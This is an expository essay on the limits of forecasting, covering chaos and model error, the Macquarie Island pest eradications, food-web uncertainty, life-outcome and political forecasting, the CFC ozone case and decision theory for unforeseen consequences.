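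A model without the butterfly effect may be the better choice for forecasting next week's weather. Errors as large as today's measurement errors grow similarly in AI and physics-based models. But a model without the butterfly effect is poorly suited to finding out how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable, because it leaves out the process that is thought to set the limit. Researchers don't yet know whether the ultimate limit is closer to two weeks or a month. In practice, forecasts for a particular day lose most of their value within about two weeks.

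### When the equation is slightly wrong

So far the main source of error has been the starting state. A forecast can also fail because the model's equations have the wrong form, which is called *structural model error*. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this is a more serious problem than error in the starting state. The paper gives Laplace's demon two apprentices with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can't measure the starting state exactly. The Freshman has the same imprecise measurements and also a slightly wrong equation.

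The apprentices have to forecast the number of fish in a pond, written as a fraction *r* of the most it can hold. The Freshman thinks that next week's fraction will be

4*r*(1 − *r*).

The true rule takes nine tenths of that figure and adds one tenth of a slightly different one:

0.9 × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + 0.1 × (16/5) × *r*(1 − 2*r*² + *r*³).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.5 percentage points over one week. For instance, if the pond is at 85.3% of capacity, the Freshman predicts 50.0% for the next week and the true figure is 49.5%.

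Both apprentices know that a single-number forecast will soon be wrong, so they forecast probabilities instead. Each starts with 1,024 values of *r* that fit the measurements, runs them all forward, and counts how many end up in each of 32 ranges. After two weeks and after four, their probabilities look similar. After eight weeks they hardly overlap. The Senior's forecast is vague but correct, while the Freshman's gives almost no probability to what actually happens. Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 starting points. The Freshman's eight-week probabilities were close to the Senior's in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as badly wrong as in the first run.

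The Freshman then opens a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, when his probabilities still look good. He sets his odds from those probabilities, so an event he considers 50% likely pays £2 for every £1 staked. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish arrive with £1,000 each. One always bets a tenth of his money on events that the odds imply are more than 50% likely, another on those between 25% and 50%, and so on for lower probabilities. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times what they started with. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and reran the game from 2,048 starting points, most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted beyond 40.

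Small errors in probability are so expensive because underestimating a chance can cost the Freshman far more than overestimating it can earn him. Suppose he gives an event a 1% chance and so pays winners £100 for every £1 staked. If its real chance is 10%, gamblers get back £10 on average for each £1. If he instead makes an event seem too likely, a gambler who bets on it can lose only the stake.

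As a crude remedy, Frigg and colleagues suggest never offering odds that imply a chance below some minimum. Two gamblers still made money with a minimum of 5%, but none did with 20%. The casino survived by paying less on events that were very unlikely according to its model. A cautious insurer does roughly the same when it charges more for a risk than its model implies the risk is worth.

### How general is the apprentices' problem?

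Frigg and colleagues call this failure the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect, and think it may affect many models. They cite mathematical work on *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its paths only slightly. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, though Frigg and colleagues admit that nobody has proved that such systems produce misleading probabilities.

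The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that the pond example gives only weak support for conclusions about real scientific models, especially climate models. The casino takes bets on the exact state of the pond in a particular week, while many climate projections concern averages over decades.

Winsberg then went further with Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas, arguing that nothing like the hawkmoth effect threatens even weather forecasts, which do depend on the starting state. They argued that both the appeal to structural stability and the pond example rest on misunderstandings. A system can fail to be structurally stable because some tiny change to its equations would eventually alter the overall pattern of its paths, even if most tiny changes would not, or would do so too late to ruin a forecast.

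The Freshman's equation for the pond is chaotic and, on average, doubles any error each week. An error of 0.005 in the first week therefore grows to about 0.64 by the eighth, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about when his forecasts failed. A measurement error of the same size would have ruined a single-number forecast just as quickly. This gives the critics some support, since a slightly wrong equation doesn't seem to spoil forecasts any faster than a slightly wrong measurement. Making the equation a thousand times more accurate would give him about ten more weeks.

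The remaining difference is that a forecaster can do more about errors in her measurements than about errors in her equations. She usually knows roughly how imprecise her instruments are, and can turn that into probabilities by running the model from many starting points. She rarely knows how wrong her equations are. She could assign probabilities to several rival models and combine their forecasts, but Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the set of all possible models, and that the true one may not be among those she has.

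How much small errors matter depends on whether forecasters can check their forecasts. A weather service can compare its probabilities with the outcome every day and correct them if they are off. Frigg and colleagues are more worried about projects such as UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that gave probabilities for quantities like the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. Nobody can test such a forecast repeatedly before having to act on it. Frigg and colleagues add that their concern is no reason to doubt that human activity is warming the climate, since basic physics and observation provide evidence that it is.

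### What people can still predict and control

Chaos destroys detailed forecasts much sooner than general ones. In the pond, the two apprentices' probabilities grew similar again by weeks 16 and 32, as both approached the long-run frequency of each fish population level. Someone who only wanted to know how often the pond would be nearly empty could have used the Freshman's equation.

Weather forecasters also take advantage of this. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to ignore fine detail and predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. They report that it roughly matches the leading European physics-based forecasts and beats them on several measures five to six weeks ahead, well beyond the point where anyone can predict the weather on a particular day.

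Even predicting averages requires a sound model. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year and found that they could become unstable, drift away from realistic conditions, or fail to reproduce the seasons. Some systems have no stable averages to predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a chaotic system's long-run pattern may change unpredictably or depend on its starting state.

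People can also control systems that they can't predict far ahead, provided that they can keep correcting them. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and correct any error smaller than a centimetre by nudging the ball. If errors grew exactly fivefold per bounce, the horizon formula implies that an error of a tenth of a millimetre would take nearly three bounces to reach a centimetre. A nudge every two bounces would therefore keep the ball in play indefinitely, although the player could never predict where an uncorrected ball would be after twenty. The system's sensitivity would help her, because a tiny push would be enough to change the ball's path, but she would lose control if she stopped watching for a few bounces.

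Heninger observed that professional pinball players mostly avoid the disks. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Catching the ball removes most of the accumulated error, and the ramp keeps new errors from growing. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game" and suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring back the chaos.

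### Would chaos hold back a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson question the common assumption that a *superintelligence* would far outperform humans at almost everything. They use the term to mean something with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that chaos keeps even the best possible performance low on some tasks, because once it has amplified atomic-scale uncertainty into large effects, extra intelligence can't recover the lost information. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate.

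Critics online objected that if plans require predictions and chaos is everywhere, humans shouldn't be able to plan either. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, by finding parts of the world that are regular enough to rely on. A superintelligence would do little better only if humans had already found nearly all of the useful regularities, and nobody has shown that they have.

Other critics argued that a planner doesn't need to predict everything, because it can choose plans that work whatever the unpredictable parts do. A person can prepare for both rain and sun without knowing which is coming. They also noted that con artists manipulate people without predicting exactly what their victims will think. One defender of the chaos argument answered that controlling a chaotic system requires continual contact with it. A manipulator who loses touch with a victim may also lose influence over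 her if her mind is chaotic enough.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Heninger and Johnson wrote that chaos doesn't make intelligence useless, and Heninger's expert players plan around chaos. His calculation allows for winning at pinball but rules out plans that need a particular ball to be in a particular place after thirty uncorrected bounces. Whether chaos would seriously hold back a superintelligence therefore depends on how many of its goals it could reach only through such plans, which we can't determine from the physics of chaos.

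The same distinction applies to the conservationist with her moths. If she uproots cactus by hand, she can check the results each season and change her methods, so she needs to forecast only about one season ahead. Once she releases the moths, she may be unable to remove them, so her forecast has to hold for as long as they keep breeding.

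## How well do we predict the effects of interventions in nature and society?

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, asked why people who act with a purpose so often get results they did not expect. He gave five reasons:

- *Ignorance*: the person does not know enough to work out what will follow, and finding out may take more time than the decision is worth.
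- *Error*: she misjudges the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- *Immediate interest*: she wants the first effect so badly that she does not consider the later ones.
- *Basic values*: she acts because her creed demands it, whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which made people rich and so weakened the ethic.
- *Self-defeating prediction*: Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery had encouraged workers to organise, which helped to prevent it.

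Merton warned against assuming that unforeseen effects are always bad. His list of causes helps explain a failure afterwards, but it doesn't show how often predictions fail or by how much. To find out, we need cases where people stated their predictions and someone measured the results.

### Rabbits, cats and a virus

Macquarie Island is a strip of grassland 34 kilometres long, about halfway between Australia and Antarctica. Cats arrived in about 1820 and rabbits in 1878, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*. By 1960 the rabbits had done so much damage that two botanists thought the grassland was doomed. Rangers brought in a flea that carries the myxoma virus, which is deadly to rabbits, and released the virus in 1978.

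The virus greatly reduced the number of rabbits, and the vegetation grew back. Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*, estimate that the population fell from more than 350,000 in the late 1970s to fewer than 30,000 through the 1980s and early 1990s. These counts are uncertain, since an earlier estimate had put the peak at only 130,000.

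The cats were also killing seabirds, by one estimate 60,000 a year in the early 1970s. According to the Australian Antarctic Division, the cats ate more birds because rabbits were scarce. In 1985 rangers began a programme to eradicate the cats, and they killed the last one in 2000. By 2005 there were about 221,000 rabbits.

The ecologist Dana Bergstrom and her colleagues used satellite images to measure how the rabbits then changed the island's vegetation. Innovations Report's *While the cat's away* quotes her estimate that by 2007 vegetation had changed on nearly 40% of the island, with moderate to severe change on almost 20% of the island. In places the rabbits had reduced tall, complex vegetation to short lawns or bare ground. Ecologists call this a *trophic cascade*, in which a change in the numbers of one species affects others through the food web.

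In their 1996 plan for removing the cats, the managers recognised that rabbit numbers might rise, and they set aside money for the virus. Critics and defenders of the programme disagree about how seriously the planners took this risk. In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues point out that the plan mentioned the possibility in a single sentence, and that other documents from the time were written on the assumption that the vegetation would go on recovering.

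### How much of the damage was due to removing the cats?

In their original 2009 paper, Bergstrom's team clearly attributed the growth in rabbits to the removal of the cats. In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues objected that the supply of virus had failed at almost the same time. No new stock was available from early 1999 to late 2000. The laboratory then made a final batch, which expired in April 2002, and rangers used the remaining stock on smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. When the cat programme began, nobody knew that the laboratory would stop making the virus.

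Dowding and colleagues thought the rabbits had increased because of some combination of less virus, plentiful food after twenty years of regrowth, fewer cats and a variable climate. They doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits, because rabbits had established themselves on an island that already had cats, and only 2,000 breeding females could produce almost 40,000 young a year. They also noted that the original analysis had treated the virus as either present or absent, without allowing for a dwindling supply.

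Bergstrom's team answered the last point with new data. Rangers had spread the virus by shooting rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it, and had counted the hits. The researchers reran their analysis for 1991 to 2006 with this count included. Removing the cats still accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits on one set of population estimates and about 40,000 on the other. The effect of the virus was small on the first set and statistically insignificant on the second. They also argued that rabbits could have survived alongside cats early on because the cats then had plenty of seabirds to eat.

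Calling the virus's effect "small" is misleading. In the first version of the model, the absence of cats raises rabbit numbers by about 46%. The virus's effect looks tiny beside this because it is measured per hit. In the same model, 500 fewer hits a year would raise rabbit numbers by about 48%, and there were hundreds of hits a year. The analysis therefore gives some evidence that cats mattered, but does not show that the virus mattered much less.

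Nobody could have reliably separated the effects of two causes that changed almost together, using sixteen years of data. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, sides with the critics, partly because rabbits had been at least as numerous in the mid-1970s, when nobody was controlling the cats. He co-wrote the critique and worked for the agency that removed the cats, so his view is not independent. The cats probably limited rabbit numbers to some extent once the virus had made rabbits scarce. The size of that effect is still unknown, although the island is one of the most closely studied in the Southern Ocean.

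If the managers' plan failed because of a decision in a laboratory on the mainland, a better model of cats and rabbits would not have helped them much. Removing the cats also helped seabirds, as intended. In 2000, grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in more than eighty years.

### Removing everything at once

In 2007 the Tasmanian and Australian governments committed A$24.7 million to eradicating rabbits, rats and mice together. Springer describes how the first attempt, in the winter of 2010, failed because low cloud and high winds grounded the helicopters for weeks. The team gave up after spreading poisoned bait over 8% of the island.

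The failed first attempt showed the team that the bait was also killing birds, especially those that scavenged on poisoned animals. Before the second attempt, in 2011, the team released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits more than two months before baiting began. Their carcasses contained no poison and had time to decay or disappear. Searchers found 0.11 carcasses per hectare that year, compared with about 0.93 per hectare of baited land in 2010.

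The planners had expected well over a hundred rabbits to survive the bait, but hunters with dogs found and killed 13. The hunters and monitoring teams then searched until March 2014, covering more than 92,000 kilometres on foot, before the agency declared success.

The size of some side effects still came as a surprise. Brown skuas, large predatory seabirds, had come to depend on rabbits during the breeding season. After the eradication, the number of skua nests fell by almost half, then recovered to 75% of its earlier level. In IMAS's *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island*, the ecologist Mary-Anne Lea explains that people had expected a decline but nobody had estimated its size. Other species have done well. BirdLife Australia moved eight kinds of seabird to lower threat categories in 2016, according to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery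 Hub's *Macquarie Island restored through pest eradication*.

### When even the direction is unknown

It is natural to think that removing a predator must help its prey. But take an island with cats, rats and petrels, where the cats eat both of the others and the rats eat petrel eggs. Removing a cat helps the petrels directly, and harms them indirectly by leaving more rats. If *d* is the number of petrels gained directly for each cat removed, *m* the number of extra rats, and *k* the number of petrels lost to each extra rat, the long-run effect is

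change in petrels = *d* − *m* × *k*.

Suppose *d* is 12 and *m* is 30. If each extra rat reduces the population by 0.2 petrels (*k* = 0.2), removing a cat adds 12 − 6 = 6 petrels. If *k* is 0.6, removing a cat subtracts 6. An ecologist who knew only that *k* was between 0.1 and 1 could not tell whether removing the cats would help the petrels.

Rayner and colleagues reported in 2007 that Cook's petrels on Little Barrier Island, New Zealand, bred less successfully after rangers removed the cats, because rats multiplied. They also reported that the petrels' breeding success recovered once the rats were gone.

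The Canadian ecologist Peter Yodzis studied the general problem in 1988. He considered *press perturbations*, in which people keep adding or removing members of one species and wait for the rest of the system to settle. In a real food web, the effect travels along many paths at once. To add them up, an ecologist writes the direct effects in a square table *A*, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the effect of one more member of species *j* on the growth rate of species *i*. If a constant push *h* is applied to the growth rates, the numbers change until the species' effects on each other cancel it:

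*A* × Δ*N* + *h* = 0, so Δ*N* = −*A*⁻¹ × *h*.

Here Δ*N* is the list of long-run changes in population sizes. Each entry in the inverse *A*⁻¹ depends on all of *A*, so a mistake about how much rats eat can reverse the predicted change for a bird that rats don't directly interact with.

Yodzis took food webs from nature, filled in the direct effects with plausible random values, and compared the results. When he knew each direct effect only to within a factor of ten, he often could not tell whether a species would increase or decrease, or which species would be affected most. He also warned that short experiments are a poor guide to long-run effects. On the petrel island, for example, the birds would do better in the first season without cats, before the rats had time to breed.

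Some ecological forecasts are still useful, because some effects have the same direction in nearly all plausible models of a food web, and ecologists can look for those. ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011) reports how Ben Raymond and colleagues did this. They pooled the results of many possible models and found strong support for removing all three pests together, since removing only one or two usually left native species under pressure. They predicted that tall tussock grass and burrowing seabirds would recover, and both have begun to. They also warned that the attempt to eradicate mice might fail, but it succeeded. They predicted the direction of ecological changes but not their size, and one island is a small test of the method.

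### Predicting a life

With people, researchers can at least collect far more data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) invited teams to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether it was struggling to pay for necessities. The teams had 12,942 variables about each family up to the child's ninth year, from a study that had followed 4,242 families since the child's birth. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest.

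A total of 160 teams sent in valid predictions, many of them using the latest machine learning. The organisers scored them by

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average.

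The organisers also tried a simple model that used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status, plus a fourth variable that was usually the same outcome measured at age nine. The best of the 160 entries predicted only slightly better than this model. Different methods also tended to mispredict outcomes for the same children, which suggests that a more sophisticated method would not have helped much.

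To find out why, some of the organisers and other researchers interviewed 40 of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2024) divides the error into two parts. One part comes from having too few families to learn the patterns from, and would shrink with data on more families. The other would remain however many families took part, because the study had not measured something important or because a decisive event happened after the last measurement. For example, a child's grades at fifteen can depend on a death in the family at thirteen, which nothing recorded at nine would reveal.

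Larger records do help predict some outcomes. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) trained a model called life2vec on detailed Danish records of people's health, work and income. It correctly predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years about 78% of the time, in a test group chosen so that about half had died. In the general population, very few people that age die within four years, so most of those the model flagged would survive.

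### Predicting what an intervention will do

A government considering a tutoring scheme needs to know how much difference the scheme makes on average, not how each child's life will turn out. A randomised trial can measure that average well even where nobody can forecast a single case, because individual good and bad luck mostly cancel out across thousands of children.

People are worse at predicting the result before the trial. Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Teams of scientists designed the programmes, which ranged from reminders to small payments. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits, but only 8% had an effect that was still measurable after the four weeks. Outside judges who forecast the results failed to identify the programmes that worked best.

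GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, has done well at a narrower version of this task. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave it the materials from 70 American survey experiments and asked it to predict the responses. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The experiments mostly measured what people said right after reading a short text, so the effects had no time to spread and people had no time to adapt.

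### Political forecasts from one year to twenty-five

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 political predictions from 284 experts over nearly two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than chance, and simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat them. Their accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

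Shorter-range forecasts have been much more accurate. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, where most questions resolved within a year. The team picked out the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers and called them *superforecasters*. This group forecast more accurately 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers did 100 days ahead. They were also scored often and could revise their forecasts as news came in, which is rare for experts commenting on the next decade.

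In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. To give long-range forecasting "a sporting chance", they chose two things that seldom change: which countries have nuclear weapons, and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. They had no such advantage with borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the time span grew.

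A plausible explanation is that a nuclear programme takes years and has visible signs, such as reactors, uranium plants and rivalries with armed neighbours. Borders can stay fixed for decades and then move in months, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up. The comparison is limited, however, because it covers only two subjects and its results depend partly on a few countries. The researchers found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

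### How far ahead have machines been tested?

Language models can now make forecasts about almost any public question. Since 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has compared them with people in an ongoing contest called ForecastBench. ForecastBench uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability given and the result, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

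In October 2025 the institute scored superforecasters at 0.081 and the best language model at 0.101, where lower is better. The models had already overtaken the typical member of the public. If they kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, though the institute gave a range of December 2025 to January 2028. It is therefore reasonable to expect the best models to be about level with superforecasters on questions of this kind by late 2026.

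Those questions mostly cover weeks or months. A contest that began in 2024 has not run long enough to score a five-year forecast, let alone a 25-year one. Researchers could test a model on the 1990s instead, but its training data includes what happened then. We do not yet have a record of how well machines predict the long-term effects of releasing an insect or passing a law.

### What the predictable cases have in common

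Slow change makes forecasting easier because assuming that tomorrow will be like today is usually right. But this helps little in predicting the rare exceptions, as we saw in the example of borders, and interventions are often meant to cause such exceptions.

The effects of an intervention are easier to predict when they depend on strong regularities and short causal chains. When biologists plan to release an insect to control a weed, for example, they can first test in a cage what it eats. Its diet is fairly stable and directly determines which plants it will damage. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed the 512 agents released against weeds and found that more than 99% had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. Nobody looks very hard for damage to unimportant plants, so the true figure may be lower.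 Even so, the kind of disaster that made biological control notorious is uncommon.

Frequent feedback helps forecasters learn which of their methods work, and it lets managers change the plan after an early failure, as they did on Macquarie Island between the two attempts.

The moth that ate Australia's prickly pear belongs to the fraction of 1% that went badly wrong. People released it on the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957, again to control cactus, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks rare native prickly pears. An entomologist in 1957 could have predicted that the moth would eat these plants if it reached them. But to foresee the damage, the entomologist would also have had to predict that it would spread across the Caribbean over more than thirty years, by wind, by sea or in a shipment of ornamental cacti.

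## Can we allow for consequences nobody has thought of?

An entomologist in 1957 could at least have described what the cactus moth might do in Florida. Other consequences happen in ways nobody has described, so no table of possible outcomes includes them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that made refrigerators safe to keep in a kitchen, had consequences of this kind.

### A safe refrigerant

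Early refrigerators used chemicals such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people, catch fire or explode if they leaked. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, led the team that developed CFCs as a replacement. The Parrot and the Igloo's *The Undoing of Thomas Midgley* quotes a *Time* report of him demonstrating one to fellow chemists in April 1930. He inhaled the gas from a dish of the boiling liquid without being poisoned, then blew it through a tube at a candle, which went out without igniting the gas.

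Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, reports that production of the two main CFCs grew from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974. In that year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published an account of where the gas went:

1. Almost nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they last for 40 to 150 years.
2. They drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would harm life on the ground.
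3. Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere splits chlorine atoms off them.
4. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine is now ready to destroy another ozone molecule.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible. Farman attributed the escape from worse damage to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*.

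To estimate the probability of ozone loss, a refrigerator manufacturer in 1930 would have needed to know, or at least suspect, all four steps. The first theory of how sunlight forms and destroys ozone dates from that year, and chemists took decades more to work out how traces of other substances speed up the destruction. Nobody could detect CFCs in the open air until the British scientist James Lovelock invented a sensitive enough instrument. The manufacturer also had no record of earlier gases thinning the ozone layer from which to calculate a frequency, so any probability she chose would have been a guess about something nobody had yet thought of.

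On the outcomes she could list, CFCs were clearly better than ammonia. She could have added only that something else might go wrong.

### A column for "something else"

The manufacturer could allow for unforeseen consequences by adding a *catch-all*, a column that stands for whatever the others leave out. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. To define it, she would need the complete set of possibilities so that she could subtract the ones on her list, and if she had that set, she would not need a catch-all. They accept a more modest version, the *subjective catch-all*, which covers only the possibilities she suspects she has left out.

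She then has to give this column a probability and a value. Suppose the new gas is ahead of ammonia by 10 on the outcomes she can name. In the catch-all, which has probability *p*, it does worse than ammonia by an amount *D*. Its overall advantage is

(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × *D*.

If *p* is 0.01 and *D* is 500, the advantage is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, and she should adopt the gas. If *D* is 2,000, it is 9.9 − 20 = −10.1, and she should not. If *D* stays at 2,000 but *p* is 0.001, she should adopt it again. She could not have worked out which of these pairs to use from what she knew in 1930. She can ignore the column only if she has reason to think that unknown trouble is equally likely and equally bad with either gas, and that is hard to believe when people have used one of them for decades and the other is new.

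Steele and Stefánsson are more hopeful. Their example is solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every scenario she can describe, and still refuse because of the consequences she can't describe. Refusing can still maximise expected value, because if the catch-all for those consequences is bad enough, it outweighs the scenarios she can describe. They point out that if her preferences are consistent, an observer can use them to work out how bad she takes the catch-all to be.

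This shows that her caution is coherent, but it doesn't help her decide how cautious to be, because the observer gets the figure from a choice she has already made. They suggest she use the past as a guide. If the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have mostly been harmful, she has some reason to give the catch-all a negative value. But she still has to decide which technologies to count, and the record may be quite different for industrial chemicals than for medicines.

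### When a new possibility turns up

Once somebody thinks of a missing possibility, they have to give it a probability and lower the old ones to make room. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same.

Suppose an engineer is sure that a refrigerator has stopped because of either a leak (0.6) or a broken motor (0.4). Then she remembers that there may be a power cut, and gives that a probability of 0.1. The first two causes now share the remaining 0.9 in the same three-to-two ratio, so their probabilities become 0.54 and 0.36. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it runs ordinary Bayesian updating backwards. If she later ruled out a power cut, ordinary updating would return the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

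The 0.1 has to come from outside the rule. The rule is appealing because it changes nothing without a reason, and a power cut has no bearing on whether leaks are more common than broken motors. When the new possibility does have a bearing on the old ones, the rule gives the wrong probabilities.

Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He thinks of two explanations. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to an innocent friendship. Someone then reminds him that his birthday is coming up, and that the two may be planning a surprise party. If he gives the party a probability of 0.5, all of which counts towards innocent friendship, an affair falls to 0.4 and innocent friendship rises to 0.6. The ratio between them changes from 4:1 to 2:3, which seems reasonable.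 Physicists similarly changed their relative confidence in rival claims about the speed of light when Einstein proposed special relativity.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani has a counterexample even to a weaker rule, which keeps the old ratios only when the new possibility is set aside. Under that rule, if the man sets the party aside, an affair is still four times as probable as an innocent friendship. In Mahtani's example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side, and you give Stonehenge 0.05. Keeping the old ratio would put heads and the lion at 0.475 each. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.45.

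Another defence splits the change into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility without changing the ratios, then reconsiders the evidence and revises them. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that could prompt the revision. They allow that the rule may hold in the narrower models for which its supporters designed it, but conclude that there is no general rule for how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of something new. The engineer can keep her ratios because she has judged that a power cut is irrelevant to them, and she has to make a new judgment for each new possibility.

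### Expecting to be surprised

Reverse Bayesianism applies after a discovery has been made. In Karni and Vierø's 2013 model, people never expect a discovery, however many they have already made. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) describes someone who has learned from experience to expect discoveries.

They use the example of two medicines for the same illness. Each may succeed, fail or lead to *x*, meaning "none of the above", such as a side effect nobody has imagined. That gives nine combinations of results. One medicine is older and has a long record, so the patient rules out *x* for it, which leaves six combinations.

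Suppose she gives the old medicine a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.4 chance of failure. She gives the new one 0.7 for success, 0.2 for failure and 0.1 for *x*. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unknown result *u*, the old medicine has an expected value of 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1*u*. She should take the new medicine unless *u* is below −1, meaning she thinks the unknown result is further below failure than success is above it. Karni and Vierø interpret *u* as her attitude to the unknown, where a low value reflects fear and a high value reflects excitement.

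Their main result is that we can recover *u* and her probabilities from her choices if those choices satisfy certain consistency conditions. Some choices also reveal that she is allowing for the unknown. If she would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one herself, she must be worried about something that neither bet covers. They let her have preferences about receiving *x* only in cases where something new has appeared, because nobody can promise her an unknown side effect if none turns up.

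The model also covers how a discovery affects her sense of ignorance. Say she gives a probability of 0.9 to the results she can describe and 0.1 to the rest, then learns of a new side effect and gives it 0.05. She might think there is now less left to find and lower the unknown to 0.05. She might keep it at 0.1, which leaves 0.85 for the results she could already describe. Or she might conclude that she knew less than she thought and raise it to 0.2. Karni and Vierø compare the first reaction to exploring the Earth, where each new region left fewer to discover, and the last to finding the structure of DNA, which opened up new questions. All three reactions are consistent with their theory, so she can't use it to choose between them.

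They contrast their approach with one by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who sort options by the kind of surprise they might bring. Grant and Quiggin rank any option that might bring a bad surprise below every option with no possible surprises. The chooser doesn't have to put a number on *u*, but the rule has a serious drawback. A refrigerator maker who suspected that the new gas might do some unknown harm would have to stay with ammonia, even if it was killing people, as long as she expected no surprises from it.

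### Plans that grow new branches

The symbol *x* still has to appear in the table before the choice. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, objects that this assumes a complete space of possibilities, even if some have only placeholder names. He compares such a space to the Aleph in Jorge Luis Borges's story, a point from which a person can see everything in the universe.

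Hammond works with decision trees, diagrams whose branches lead from each choice or chance event to the next and end in outcomes. He calls a tree *enlivened* if it can grow new branches after the person has started along it. In one of his examples, Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The sorceress Circe warns him about them, then tells him that he can block his crew's ears with wax, and that he can listen safely himself if they tie him to the mast. Each piece of advice adds something to his tree.

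In the simplest case, a new branch appears in the middle of an old one, and a chance event decides whether the person ends up on it. New branches can grow from that branch in turn, so nobody can ever draw the whole tree. Hammond proposes that the person stop where the tree becomes too hard to draw and write down a numerical estimate of how well things will go from there. She then works back from these estimates to her first choice in the usual way. Hammond argues that the standard case for maximising expected value still holds for a tree of this kind.

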